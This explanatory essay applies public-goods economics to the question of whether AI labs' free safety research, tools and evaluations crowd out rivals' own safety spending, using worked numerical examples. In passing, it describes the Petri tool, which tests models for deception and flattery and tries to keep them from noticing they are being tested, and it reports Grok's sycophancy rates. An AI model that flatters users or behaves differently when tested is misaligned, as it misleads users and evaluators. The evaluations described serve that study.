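# Whether one AI lab's free safety research, tools and evaluations reduce its rivals' own safety investment

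## What safety goods are and how rivals can respond to them

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. These companies compete for customers, researchers and computer chips, but they give away part of their safety work by publishing research, putting testing software online and releasing the questions they use to test their own models. A *safety good* is any research, tool, dataset or evaluation of this kind that other developers can use or benefit from without paying for it. The developer that funds and releases it is the *donor lab*.

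When a lab releases safety research, tools or evaluations for free, other developers can make their systems safer at little cost. The release may also change how much safety work they do themselves. A rival that can download a good test may stop writing its own, or it may hire people to extend the one it downloaded. The value of the release depends on both effects.

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic's researchers published in 2022, is an example of released research. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that in constitutional AI, another AI model ranks the answers, following principles written by people. DeepSeek later used the method to train DeepSeek-V3, with the model's own votes on answers as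 feedback. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this improved the model's alignment, meaning its fit with intended behaviour, and its scores in subjective evaluations.

Petri is a free software tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 for testing any language model for deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests. One AI model, the auditor, plays out a scenario with the model under test, and a second, the judge, scores the transcript. Unlike a published idea, this kind of software needs upkeep. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), for example, added 70 scenarios and new measures to keep models from noticing that they are being tested. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the company passed development to an independent nonprofit in May 2026. Anthropic said it did this so that the industry would see the results as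 neutral. The outside user it highlights is the UK's AI Security Institute, which is a government body, not a competitor.

xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, has used Anthropic's published 2023 test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. The test pairs a factual question with a misleading hint and counts how often the model follows the hint. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the document released with that model, reports a sycophancy rate of 7 percent for the older Grok 4, and 19 and 23 percent for the two configurations of Grok 4.1. xAI had trained the new model against sycophancy and still published a worse figure than before. Evaluations measure faults without fixing them. By August 2026 the company had switched to an internal sycophancy benchmark, on which xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.04 percent. Because the two tests differ,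 the later number can't be taken as an improvement on the earlier ones.

### Why developers under-supply safety knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a good as *rivalrous* if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and *excludable* if people can be kept from using it. A public good is neither. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out that the computing power, money and skilled people used in safety research are rivalrous and excludable, but the knowledge it produces often has the character of a public good. For example, any number of labs can use the result of an experiment, even though the chip that ran it could not run another lab's experiment at the same time.

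In *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, Paul David (2003) credits Thomas Jefferson with the point that sharing an idea doesn't diminish it. Jefferson compared it to lighting one candle from another. David adds that knowledge is hard to keep exclusive while using it, because a visible result shows that some method of achieving it exists. For example, a competitor that sees a model withstand attacks that break other models learns that a defense against those attacks is possible.

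A lab can still exclude rivals from some benefits of its safety work. If it keeps a testing tool on its own servers, the tool is what economists call a club good, non-rivalrous but closed to outsiders. It becomes a public good only when the lab releases it. Even if the lab never releases the tool, it cannot stop rivals from benefiting when better testing prevents an accident that would have hurt everyone.

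The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of two people and a radio station, applied to two labs, shows why safety tools are under-supplied. Suppose a tool costs 150 to build and is worth 100 to each lab. It is worth building, because if the labs split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But a lab that builds it alone loses 50, while the other gains 100 without paying. Each lab does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so neither builds the tool. This is the *free-rider problem*, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists among the obstacles that block safety measures even when everyone agrees on their value.

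With these numbers, no lab would give anything away. The example is closer to the AI industry if one lab values the tool more than the other. If the tool is worth 200 to one lab, because it cares more about accidents or has more to lose from them, that lab will pay the whole 150 and still gain 50. The other lab gets its 100 free. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and stake in a public good to provide it regardless of what others contribute. They are writing about states, but the description also fits a donor lab.

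*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because it has large fixed costs that come before any result and much of its benefit goes to others. Companies also have less incentive to prevent harms from AI because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, many of these harms fall on third parties or are too diffuse and delayed to trace to a company.

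*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several others that build competing products on it. In the model, competition generally pushes the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the gains its work creates further down the chain. A lab that publishes its safety research for free collects even less of those gains.

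Blomquist and colleagues also see dangers in treating safety as a public good. The label may blur the responsibility of the few developers and states best placed to act. It may also discourage private investment, because companies would expect to share their advances while bearing the costs alone. This second danger concerns the donor's willingness to give, not how recipients respond. Free riding doesn't establish how they respond either, because a company that contributes nothing toward a good it enjoys may never have intended to contribute. The free work has changed that company's behaviour only if it would otherwise have done more.

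### Five responses to a gift

Suppose a donor lab releases a tool that finds dangerous behaviour in models before they reach the public.

A rival may cut part of its own testing team because the donated tool now does the same work. This is *crowding out*, a fall in the rival's own safety effort caused by what the donor lab gives away.

A rival may instead keep its safety team unchanged and release a more capable model, or release it sooner, because the tool has made doing so less dangerous. This is called *risk compensation*. The economist Philip Trammell, who has modelled how a single lab responds to outside safety work, distinguishes it from crowding out. The distinction matters in practice because a safety budget can show a cut in safety work but not a riskier release. Risk compensation need not cancel the whole safety gain. In the calibrated race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the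 Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), more productive safety work leads labs to raise the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, but the risk of catastrophe still falls.

A rival may also use the gift for *reputational cover*, by running the donated test or publicly endorsing the donor's research to get credit for safety without matching effort of its own.

A rival may also do nothing with a free tool, because the tool doesn't fit its systems or because it has nobody who can run it. David concedes that people must often pay a fixed cost to learn how to use knowledge, even when the knowledge is free, and a lab with no safety staff faces all of that cost.

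Finally, a rival may build on the free work and do more safety work than it would have done without it, which is *crowding in*. A free tool might expose a fault that the rival then pays engineers to fix, or save it the early work that had made a testing programme look too expensive. DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI could be an example, but the company could equally have adopted the method as a cheap way to improve its product and spent no more on alignment than it would have anyway. An outsider who knows only that DeepSeek used the method cannot tell which happened.

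A single rival can combine several of these responses, and two rivals can react to the same release in opposite ways.

### The offset rate

The *offset rate* is the share of a gift's direct safety benefit that rivals' responses cancel. The direct benefit is the gain in safety that would follow if rivals used the gift and otherwise carried on exactly as before. Written out,

offset rate = (direct benefit − actual benefit) ÷ direct benefit.

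A gift might add 10 units of safety, where a unit is, for example, a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of a serious accident. If rivals then cut 4 units' worth of their own safety work, the world is 6 units safer and the offset rate is 0.4. The table compares this response with other hypothetical responses to the same gift.

| What the rivals do | Effect of the response | Net gain | Offset rate |
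|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use the gift and change nothing else | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cut their own safety work | −4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Keep their safety work and take more risk | −6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Do both | −10 | 0 | 1 |
| Do both, and take still more risk | −12 | −2 | 1.2 |
| Build on the gift | +3 | 13 | −0.3 |

At a rate of 1, the donor lab has spent its money for no gain in safety, and above 1 the gift has done net harm. Crowding in makes the rate negative. Reputational cover has no row in the table because credit alone doesn't change how safe any system is. It affects safety through the cuts and risks it lets a rival get away with. A low rate doesn't prove that a gift succeeded, because if rivals ignore the tool, there is hardly any benefit to offset.

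The 4 in the example is a quantity of safety, not money, and the two can change by very different amounts. Suppose a rival's own test suite catches 50 of every 100 dangerous faults, the donated suite catches 70, and the two together would catch 75. The direct benefit of the donation is therefore 25 faults. If the rival scraps its own suite to save money and relies on the donated one, its spending on test development drops to zero, which looks like complete crowding out. Yet it catches 70 faults, 20 more than before. Scrapping its own suite loses only 5 of the 25 faults, so the offset rate is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2.

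David counts avoiding duplicated research among the main benefits of open science. A company that avoids duplication would spend less, so a critic who looked only at budgets would count one of the purposes of sharing as a failure. The critic could just as easily miss a real failure, because a rival can keep its safety budget steady while taking on enough extra risk to cancel the benefit of the shared work.

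The effect on safety depends largely on how the rival uses the resources it saves. If it moves the staff who wrote its old test suite to a neglected safety problem, its total safety effort has not fallen. But it might put the resources into capabilities instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), describes a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, with reference shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Gan asks where extra safety compute should come from, but the same figures can be used to estimate the effect of cutting it. If the lab moves two percentage points from safety to capability research, and the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, as in Gan's illustration, capabilities advance about 2 percent faster. If the lab gives those two points to customers, it loses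 the same amount of safety research but does not reach dangerous capabilities any sooner.

### Paying rivals to stay careless

One argument against giving away safety work is that it encourages rivals to neglect their own. A developer that skimps on safety risks accidents, lawsuits, lost customers and the departure of researchers who object. A donor lab that hands out tests and fixes lowers these risks for everyone, including *laggards*, developers that invest less in safety than their peers, however capable their models are. A laggard that expects the next fix to arrive free has less reason to build a team that could produce one. Economists call this *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because someone else will bear or reduce the consequences. The donor also spends money on safety that the laggard can put into a stronger product. Over several years, the donor may lose ground to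 the laggard, and the laggard may have no safety staff of its own if the donor stops giving.

However, a rival that does no safety work has none to cut, so crowding out cannot offset whatever it gains from using the free work. Rivals with large safety programmes have the most to cut, but they are not the ones the worry is about.

Free safety work can crowd out investment even at a rival that has no safety team to cut. Crowding out is a fall relative to what the rival would otherwise have done, and this rival might have hired a team the next year, after a scandal or under pressure from a large customer. If free tools or research let it put off that hiring, they have crowded out safety work it would have done. A lab without any safety staff can also take more risk once the tools improve.

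It is also hard for outsiders to know that a rival does no safety work. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes a launch in July 2025 without the safety documentation that was by then usual in the industry, although xAI claimed to have run evaluations internally. The company published a model card the following month. Before then, outsiders could not have known whether xAI had a safety programme that it might cut in response to another lab's free safety work.

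## The economic theory of crowding out when several parties fund a shared good

How much a rival cuts its own safety work after another lab gives safety work away depends on what the rival was funding before. Economists have a standard model of several parties funding a good that they all enjoy, and have applied it to charities, military alliances and environmental problems. In the model, each party divides a fixed amount of resources between private use and the shared good. It cares about the total amount of the shared good, but not about who paid for it. For an AI lab, the shared good would be safety across the industry, and private use would be everything the lab does for its own advantage, such as training more capable models.

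Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, analysed a model in which any number of parties fund a shared good. Ley (1996), a survey with the same title, sets out the model for two parties. Party 1 has resources w₁, contributes g₁ to the shared good and keeps x₁ = w₁ − g₁. Party 2 does the same with w₂, so total contributions are G = g₁ + g₂. Each party chooses the contribution that leaves it best off, taking the other's as given. An equilibrium is a pair of contributions at which neither party would gain by changing its own. The model also assumes *normality*, meaning that a party with more resources would want more of both the shared good and what it keeps for itself. Under these assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium.

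### A rival that cuts back

A rival with 100 units of resources might value x units of private use at ln(x), the natural logarithm of x, and G units of total safety at 0.25 ln(G). Each extra unit is worth less to the rival than the one before, because logarithms rise ever more slowly. If nobody else contributes, the rival does best by putting 20 units into safety and keeping 80.

Now a donor lab gives T units of safety. At the rival's best choice, the last unit of its resources is worth the same in either use, so

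1 ÷ (100 − g) = 0.25 ÷ (g + T), which gives g = 20 − 0.8T.

After a gift of 10, the rival cuts its own safety spending from 20 to 12. Total safety is 22, so the gift has added only 2, and the offset rate is 0.8. The rival treats the gift as extra income, so it now counts 110 units instead of 100 and still wants a fifth of them in safety. The 8 units it no longer spends on safety go to private use, which rises from 80 to 88. For a lone rival in this model, the offset rate is one minus the share of any extra resources that it would put into safety.

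The offset is larger with four such rivals. Under the condition above, each rival keeps its private use at four times total safety, so each extra unit of total safety comes with 16 extra units of private use across the four rivals. Of every 17 units given, 16 go to private use and one adds to total safety. Total safety is G = (400 + T) ÷ 17, where T is the gift, and the offset rate is 16/17, or about 0.94.

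| Gift | A lone rival gives | Total safety | Offset rate | Each of four rivals gives | Total safety | Offset rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | – | 5.9 | 23.5 | – |
| 10 | 12 | 22 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 24.1 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 4 | 24 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 24.7 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 0.80 | 0 | 25 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.40 | 0 | 50 | 0.47 |

Once the gift reaches 25 units, rivals contribute nothing, whether there is one of them or four. They have nothing left to withdraw, so every further unit adds fully to the total. The share of the whole gift that is offset therefore falls as the gift grows. A donor lab that gave 10 units and saw almost no improvement might wrongly conclude that giving is futile, when its gift was too small.

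Even without a donor, four rivals acting separately supply far less safety than would be best for them jointly. Their contributions total 23.5. If they could agree on the jointly best amount, each would give 20, for a total of 80.

The normality assumption keeps the offset rate between 0 and 1. A rival that feels richer wants at least a little more safety, so it never cuts its own safety investment by more than it received. A gift can do net harm only through something outside this model, such as a rival taking more risk.

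### Moving resources between contributors

*The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) proved a stronger result, now known as the neutrality theorem, about transfers between contributors rather than outside gifts. Such transfers leave the total contribution unchanged. If two of the rivals above have 100 units each and no outside gift, each gives 11.1 units and total safety is 22.2. If 5 units of resources then move from the first rival to the second, the first cuts its contribution to 6.1, the second raises its own to 16.1, and the total is still 22.2. Each also still keeps 88.9 units for private use.

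Adding the two rivals' budgets shows why. Each rival's private use is four times G, so their combined resources equal G + 4G + 4G, or 9G. G therefore depends only on combined resources, and dividing them differently changes neither G nor either rival's private use. Warr's proof generalizes this argument. At each contributor's best choice, its private use depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good. That relationship can differ between contributors, so the theorem holds even if one cares far more about the public good than another.

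Warr's theorem holds only if there is a single public good, everyone who gains or loses resources already contributes to it, and nobody loses more than they were giving. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that larger transfers change who contributes, and therefore the total. If 20 units move from the first rival to the second in the example, the first has 80 left, which is less than it would want to keep for private use, so it gives nothing. The second now has 120 and gives 24, so total safety rises from 22.2 to 24.

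When the contributors themselves pay for a gift to a shared cause, the theorem implies that the gift displaces an equal amount of other giving. People sometimes cite it as proof that this holds for any gift. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the work that followed, explain that if a government taxes contributors a fixed sum and spends the money on the public good, they cut their own contributions dollar for dollar. If the government taxes the lone rival 10 units and spends them on safety, the rival gives 10 instead of 20, and the total stays at 20.

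A donor lab's gift does not reduce its rivals' resources. The lone rival still has its 100 units and also benefits from 10 units of safety that it didn't pay for. It is therefore better off and spends part of the gain on safety, which accounts for the 2 extra units in the example. The neutrality theorem fits an industry fund better than a gift. If the four rivals each had to pay 3 units into a common safety fund, each would cut its separate contribution from 5.9 to 2.9, and total safety spending would stay the same.

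The theorem is fairly accurate for volunteers in a laboratory. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in which a surprise redistribution left total contributions unchanged, although individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts.

### Where the prediction breaks down

In this model, a party can easily end up giving nothing, and so have nothing to withdraw. With four rivals of 100 units each, total safety is 23.5. A fifth lab would contribute only if it had more than four times that total, about 94 units. A lab with 90 units would therefore give nothing, even though it is nearly as rich as the others and has identical preferences. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that the fraction of people who contribute in the model shrinks toward zero as the population grows. Real charities have many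 small donors, and Andreoni concluded that the model has little predictive power unless it includes other motives for giving.

Andreoni added a motive called *warm glow*, the satisfaction people get from giving itself, whatever it adds to the total. Andreoni set out the idea in 1989. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990) applied it to charity and called the simpler model's predictions extreme and implausible. If people value their own giving for its own sake, someone else's gift can't fully replace it.

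If the lone rival's weight of 0.25 on safety is split into 0.15 for the total and 0.10 for its own contribution, it still gives 20 without a gift. After a gift of 10, it gives about 16.2, compared with 12 when the whole weight was on the total, so the offset rate drops from 0.8 to 0.38. If the whole weight were on its own contribution, it would give 20 with or without the gift, and the offset rate would be zero.

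Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) point out in *Why Do People Give?* that, with mixed motives, crowding out also depends on how much others already give, so a single measurement isn't enough to determine how strong the warm glow is. For the rival with split weights, a very small gift displaces contributions at a rate of 0.48, but once the gift reaches 50, a further unit displaces only 0.04. An estimate from small gifts would therefore greatly overstate how much this rival cuts back when a large gift grows by another unit.

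A company can get benefits from its own safety work that a rival's free work doesn't provide. Its engineers learn how its models fail, and researchers who care about safety may be more willing to join. In the model, these benefits have the same effect as the warm glow a person feels from giving, because the company gets them only by contributing itself.

The neutrality theorem also fails when contributors are unequally productive, because it assumes that every contributor needs the same resources to produce a unit of the public good. Suppose one lab gets two units of safety from each unit of resources and another, equally rich, gets one. The more productive lab uses 20 units of resources to supply 40 units of safety. The other stops contributing once total safety reaches 25, so it contributes nothing. Any transfer of resources from the second lab to the first would raise total safety.

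While an unproductive rival is still contributing, each unit of safety given from outside displaces 0.8 of a unit of the rival's own, the same rate as for a productive rival. But the unproductive rival stops contributing at a smaller gift. If safety costs it twice as much as in the original example, it contributes 10 units when alone and nothing once the gift reaches 12.5. A gift of 25 then raises the total from 10 to 25, an offset rate of 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the more productive rival. By this reasoning, crowding out offsets less of a donor lab's gift when its rivals are worse at safety work.

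AI safety also consists of several goods, and Warr's proof doesn't extend directly to more than one. Faias and colleagues describe a later result by Richard Cornes and Jun-ichi Itaya, in which neutrality still holds if some contributors link the different goods. Suppose one lab funds only evaluations, another funds evaluations and research into how models work internally, and a third funds only that research. If resources move from the first lab to the third, the first cuts its evaluations, the second shifts money from research into evaluations to compensate, the third spends more on research, and both totals are unchanged. A gift of evaluations could likewise lead the second lab to move its own money into research. Anyone who looked only at that lab's evaluation budget would see a cut and miss the increase in its research spending.

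*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also depends on contributors ignoring how their own contributions change the relative prices of private goods. Large AI companies may not be able to ignore this, since their decisions can change chip prices and researchers' salaries.

Uncertainty about what others will do can shrink or enlarge the cut a funder makes in its own contribution. Suppose the lone rival has to set its safety budget before it knows whether the donor will give 0 or 20 units, with even odds. If the rival could count on the average gift of 10, it would give 12 units. Instead it gives about 15.2, to protect itself in case nothing arrives, and the offset rate falls from 0.8 to about 0.48. A testing tool that its donor might abandon next year should therefore displace less of a rival's own work than one with guaranteed upkeep, even though the guarantee makes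 the tool more useful.

The effect reverses if the rival must act first and a donor may step in later. If the donor tops safety up to a fixed level, a unit that the rival buys makes a difference only when the donor would not have supplied it anyway. If the donor is as likely to step in as not, that unit is worth half as much to the rival, so the rival buys fewer. Faias and colleagues cite work that identifies conditions under which neutrality survives even when contributors don't know one another's incomes.

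### Committing to give little

In the analysis so far, all parties choose their contributions at the same time. In 1994, Hal Varian, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, examined what happens if one party can commit first. Ley explains that the first mover works out how the second will respond to each possible contribution, then picks the contribution whose result it likes best.

In the earlier example, two rivals with 100 units each give 11.1 units when they choose simultaneously. If one can commit to giving nothing, the other gives 20. The first then has 11.1 more units for private use and loses only 2.2 units of safety, which leaves it better off by its own preferences. Varian proved that total contributions are never higher under sequential giving than under simultaneous giving, and here they fall from 22.2 to 20.

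The first rival has to make its commitment believable. Announcing that it will spend nothing on safety would not be enough if everyone expected it to relent. Closing its safety team and signing long contracts that tie up its money in training larger models would be more convincing.

A lab known to fill every gap in safety work encourages this behaviour. The second rival in the example already makes up 80 percent of whatever the first withholds. A donor lab committed to keeping industry safety at a fixed level would make up all of it. A rival could then stop its safety work entirely without any loss of safety, and it would have a strong incentive to do so. The economist James Buchanan called this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma, in which the certainty of one person's help gives others a reason to put themselves in need of it.

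Crowding out does not by itself mean that the donor lab should stop giving. Suppose each lab has 100 units, and the donor puts a weight of 0.4 on safety while the rival puts 0.25. If they choose simultaneously, the donor gives 28.6 and the rival gives nothing. If the donor could credibly commit to giving nothing, the rival would give 20. The donor would be better off overall because it would keep all its resources, but total safety would fall from 28.6 to 20. A donor that wants the safest industry would therefore be reducing safety to divide the spending more fairly. The threat would also be hard to make credible, because everyone knows the donor would want to give if the rival did not.

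Experiments with people have produced less extreme behaviour than Varian's theory predicts. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) had pairs of participants contribute either together or in turn. In one version of the game, contributing in turn lowered the total, as the theory predicts, but first movers didn't get the advantage it also predicts. The working-paper version attributes this to second movers sometimes punishing a low first contribution by giving less than was in their own interest, which pushed first movers to give more than they otherwise would.

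A donor lab that cares mainly about preventing accidents is badly placed to punish anyone this way, since the punishment is less safety. Other motives could still make early giving productive. Faias and colleagues describe Robert Sugden's model of reciprocity, in which people feel obliged to match what others give, as long as the others have given at least what was expected of them. Among parties who follow this rule, a generous first contribution would lead to more giving. It is doubtful that companies competing for the same customers feel any such obligation, though their employees might.

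### Whether AI companies are contributors

The high offset rates in these examples all depend on rivals paying for industry-wide safety because they care about its total level. A company can benefit from industry-wide safety without ever paying for it. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an essay on modelling AI governance, describes two developers who are both harmed by a disaster at either one. If both are careful, each earns 1. A risky action triples a developer's own payoff but carries an independent 50% chance of leaving both with nothing. If only one takes the risk, it expects 1.5 and the careful one expects 0.5. If both take it, each expects 0.75. Each developer therefore does better by taking the risk, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful.

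In this example, a gift that halved the chance of disaster from the risky action would displace no safety effort, because the developers were making none. Both would still take the risk, and the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 75 percent to 44 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a party can have a great deal at stake and still contribute nothing.

A company that cares only about money may still pay for shared safety if it has enough to lose from accidents. It buys safety until another unit would cost more than it saves the company, and the total level it aims for doesn't depend on how rich it is. So if an outsider donates safety, the company cuts its own spending by the same amount, until the donations alone meet the target. Companies with less at stake contribute nothing even before the donation.

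The donor lab may itself be the company with the most to lose. If its rivals have less at stake and care only about money, they would fund shared safety only if the total fell far below what the donor now provides. A somewhat larger gift would therefore displace nothing. The donor's original decision to give may still have displaced some work, if one of those rivals would otherwise have funded a smaller amount on its own.

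Some AI companies have founders and staff who worry about catastrophe for reasons other than profit, and several publish safety research that anyone can use. These companies look more like the contributors in the standard model, and the theory predicts the most crowding out among them. But having a safety team doesn't make a company a contributor in this sense. xAI, for example, had an ordinary commercial reason to train Grok 4.1 not to flatter its users. Work that protects only a firm's own product counts as private use in the standard model, and a gift can have quite different effects on it.

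The model's prediction about new money also seems hard to reconcile with how AI companies behave. If one of the four rivals receives 10 more units of resources, it puts 7.6 of them into safety, the other three respond by cutting 2.4 each, and total safety rises by only 0.6. A contributing lab that raised a billion dollars should therefore spend about three-quarters of it on safety. By comparison, Li Gan's illustrative lab devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety. The share of new money that a lab spends on safety could in principle differ greatly from its average share, but three-quarters would be extraordinary.

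Most AI companies either aren't trying to raise the industry's total level of safety or contribute to it largely for benefits that only their own work brings. Either possibility suggests that the offset rate from crowding out is well below 0.94, and measured rates in charity are also generally well short of complete. We can't derive the figure for AI from theory alone, because that would take evidence of what each company would have spent without the gift.

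## How the answer depends on whether the gift replaces a rival's work or makes it cheaper

Much of what AI companies spend on safety protects their own products from lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers. How a company with these motives reacts to free safety research, tools or evaluations depends on whether they replace work it was already paying for or make that work cheaper.

Some gifts are *substitutes*, which do a job the rival would otherwise have done itself, such as a ready-made filter that blocks requests for help with weapons and needs nobody to run it. Others are *cheaper inputs*, which lower the cost of a job without finishing it. Anthropic's testing tool Petri is one, because the company using it still needs people to decide what to test for and fix the faults. A *complement* is useful only alongside something the rival must supply. For example, a published training method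 that only experienced alignment researchers could get working is useful only to a rival that has such researchers.

### A free filter and a free tool

Suppose a rival can buy s units of safety at a price of c per unit, and expects accidents to cost it 100·exp(−s). Without any safety work it expects to lose 100. Each unit removes about 63 percent of whatever losses remain, so the first unit saves 63, the next 23 and the one after that 9. The rival chooses s to make its total cost as small as possible:

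c·s + 100·exp(−s).

The rival keeps buying safety until a little more would cost as much as it saves. With this formula, that happens when expected losses have fallen to c, the price per unit. At a price of 10, the rival buys 2.30 units, spends 23 and has expected losses of 10.

If a donor lab releases a filter worth 1 unit, the rival still wants 2.30 units in total, so it buys 1.30. Its spending drops to 13, its expected losses stay at 10, and the offset rate is 1. This is higher than the lone rival's rate of 0.8 in the standard model because a company that buys safety only to avoid losses has no reason to spend its savings on more safety.

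A filter worth 3 units would provide more safety than the rival wanted, so the rival would stop buying its own, and its expected losses would fall to 5. The offset rate would still be 0.47, because losses would have fallen to 0.5 if the rival had also kept up its own work.

Suppose the donor instead releases an auditing tool that halves the price of safety to 5. The rival buys 3.00 units, spends 15 and expects to lose 5. Its spending has fallen by about a third, while its expected losses have halved. It would be hard to tell the two gifts apart from the rival's budget alone, since spending drops to 13 with the small filter and 15 with the tool, even though the filter made nobody safer. The rival's response still cancels part of the tool's benefit. Had it gone on spending 23, it could have bought 4.61 units and cut its losses to 1, a reduction of 9 instead of 5. The offset rate is therefore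 4/9, or 0.44.

A rival with weaker safety staff pays more for each unit of safety. The table adds one such rival that pays 60 per unit and a laggard that pays 120.

| | Price of 10 | Price of 60 | Price of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | spends 23, loses 10 | spends 31, loses 60 | spends 0, loses 100 |
| Filter worth 1 unit | spends 13, loses 10 | spends 0, loses 37 | spends 0, loses 37 |
| Tool that halves the price | spends 15, loses 5 | spends 36, loses 30 | spends 31, loses 60 |

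At a price of 120, the laggard buys no safety on its own, because even the first bit costs more than it saves. It therefore has no work to withdraw and gets the whole benefit of the filter. The tool lowers the price enough for the laggard to start buying, which is crowding in. In this example, halving the price lowers a rival's spending if the old price was below 50 and raises it if the old price was between 50 and 200. If the old price was 200 or more, the rival still buys nothing at half the price.

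The complete offset at a price of 10 also depends on the price staying the same however much the rival buys. Good safety engineers are scarce, so each extra unit might cost more than the last. If the price rose in proportion to the amount bought and reached 10 at the same 2.30 units, the rival would respond to the small filter by keeping 1.64 units of its own. Its losses would fall to 7.1, and the offset rate would be 0.55.

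The rival in these examples counts only its own losses. When outsiders bear most of the harm from some kind of accident, the rival may be doing no work to prevent it, in which case a gift that helps prevent it displaces nothing. But the rival then has little reason to use the gift, especially if doing so slows its product down.

A safety tool may also make other work cheaper. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model that its author built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which companies split their spending between safety and performance. When computing power gets cheaper for identical companies, safety improves only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that an equal increase in spending on both raises safety by more. An auditing tool that also helps engineers find ordinary bugs is partly a general input like computing power. Even a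 tool that helps only with safety saves the rival money that it can spend on speed.

### Free safety from a supplier

Tsoy finds the same kind of displacement between a company that supplies a language model and the firms that build products on it. The supplier first collects n examples for safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model, and each firm collects k more examples for its own product. The supplier's data fit any one firm's task less well, so n of its examples are worth only n^ρ of the firm's own, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. Accidents become rarer as k + n^ρ grows.

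Each firm's most profitable choice is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ),

where k_m is the total amount of safety data the firm wants, whoever collects it. This target is higher when accidents are more costly and lower when data are more expensive. The firm makes up the difference between its target and what the supplier has provided, so the total is whichever is larger, k_m or n^ρ.

Suppose each firm wants 100 examples' worth of safety data and ρ is 0.5, so that the supplier's contribution counts as its square root. If the supplier collects 2,500 examples, they are worth 50. Each firm collects another 50, and its total is 100, the same as without the supplier. If the supplier collects 14,400, they are worth 120, so the firms collect nothing and the total rises to 120. The supplier's first 10,000 examples therefore add nothing to safety, and the next 4,400 add 20 examples' worth.

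Those first 10,000 examples still save money, because one dataset replaces separate work at every firm. The supplier recovers part of the saving through its fees. Tsoy shows that a supplier with enough customers can profit by providing so much data that those customers stop investing altogether. A donor lab that charges no fees doesn't have this incentive.

Tsoy gets the same displacement for any smooth cost of accidents that falls as data accumulate, as long as each extra example helps less than the one before. The result also requires that the supplier's data and the firm's data simply add up. If the supplier's contribution made the firm's own data more useful, the firm would have less reason to cut back.

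An appendix to Tsoy's paper covers firms that want different amounts of safety. Suppose three firms want 40, 100 and 160 examples' worth of safety, and the supplier provides 80. The firms that want 100 and 160 collect the remaining 20 and 80 themselves, and end up no safer than if the supplier had provided nothing. The laggard, which wanted 40, gets 80 and stops collecting. It looks more careless if judged by its own effort, but its product is the only one that the supplier's work has made safer.

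Tsoy also considers a subsidy that lowers the firms' own cost of safety data, which affects them as a cheaper input would. The subsidy raises total safety if the firms are still investing. In one plausible setting of the model, doubling the data halves the accident costs that data can prevent, and halving the cost of each example then raises the target from 100 to 141. The supplier cuts back because its data now save its customers less and so earn it less in fees. If it had been collecting 2,500 examples, it would now collect 625. The firms more than make up for this, so the total still reaches 141.

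A rule that forces the supplier to do more can leave total safety unchanged. If a regulator made the supplier collect 6,400 examples instead of 2,500, the firms would cut their own collection from 50 to 20, and total safety would stay at 100 examples' worth. Requiring every finished product to have at least 120 examples' worth would raise the total, although Tsoy warns that a strict requirement could lead firms to stop using the model.

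This model describes a supplier and its customers, but an AI lab that gives safety work to its rivals collects no fee from them and may lose business to them. In Tsoy's product market, a firm earns less when its competitors' costs fall, so a lab that gave them safety data would pay for the data and then face stronger competition. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only everyday failures, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer with more training data and cost the firm money when they happen. The case for complete displacement is strongest for commercially motivated work on such failures, and much weaker for research on dangers that no customer has yet complained about.

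### Methods that need in-house expertise

The three rivals that pay 10, 60 and 120 for a unit of safety would respond differently to a gift that complements their own work. Suppose a donor lab publishes a method worth 1.5 units of safety, but a company can use the method only if it does at least 1 unit of its own safety work.

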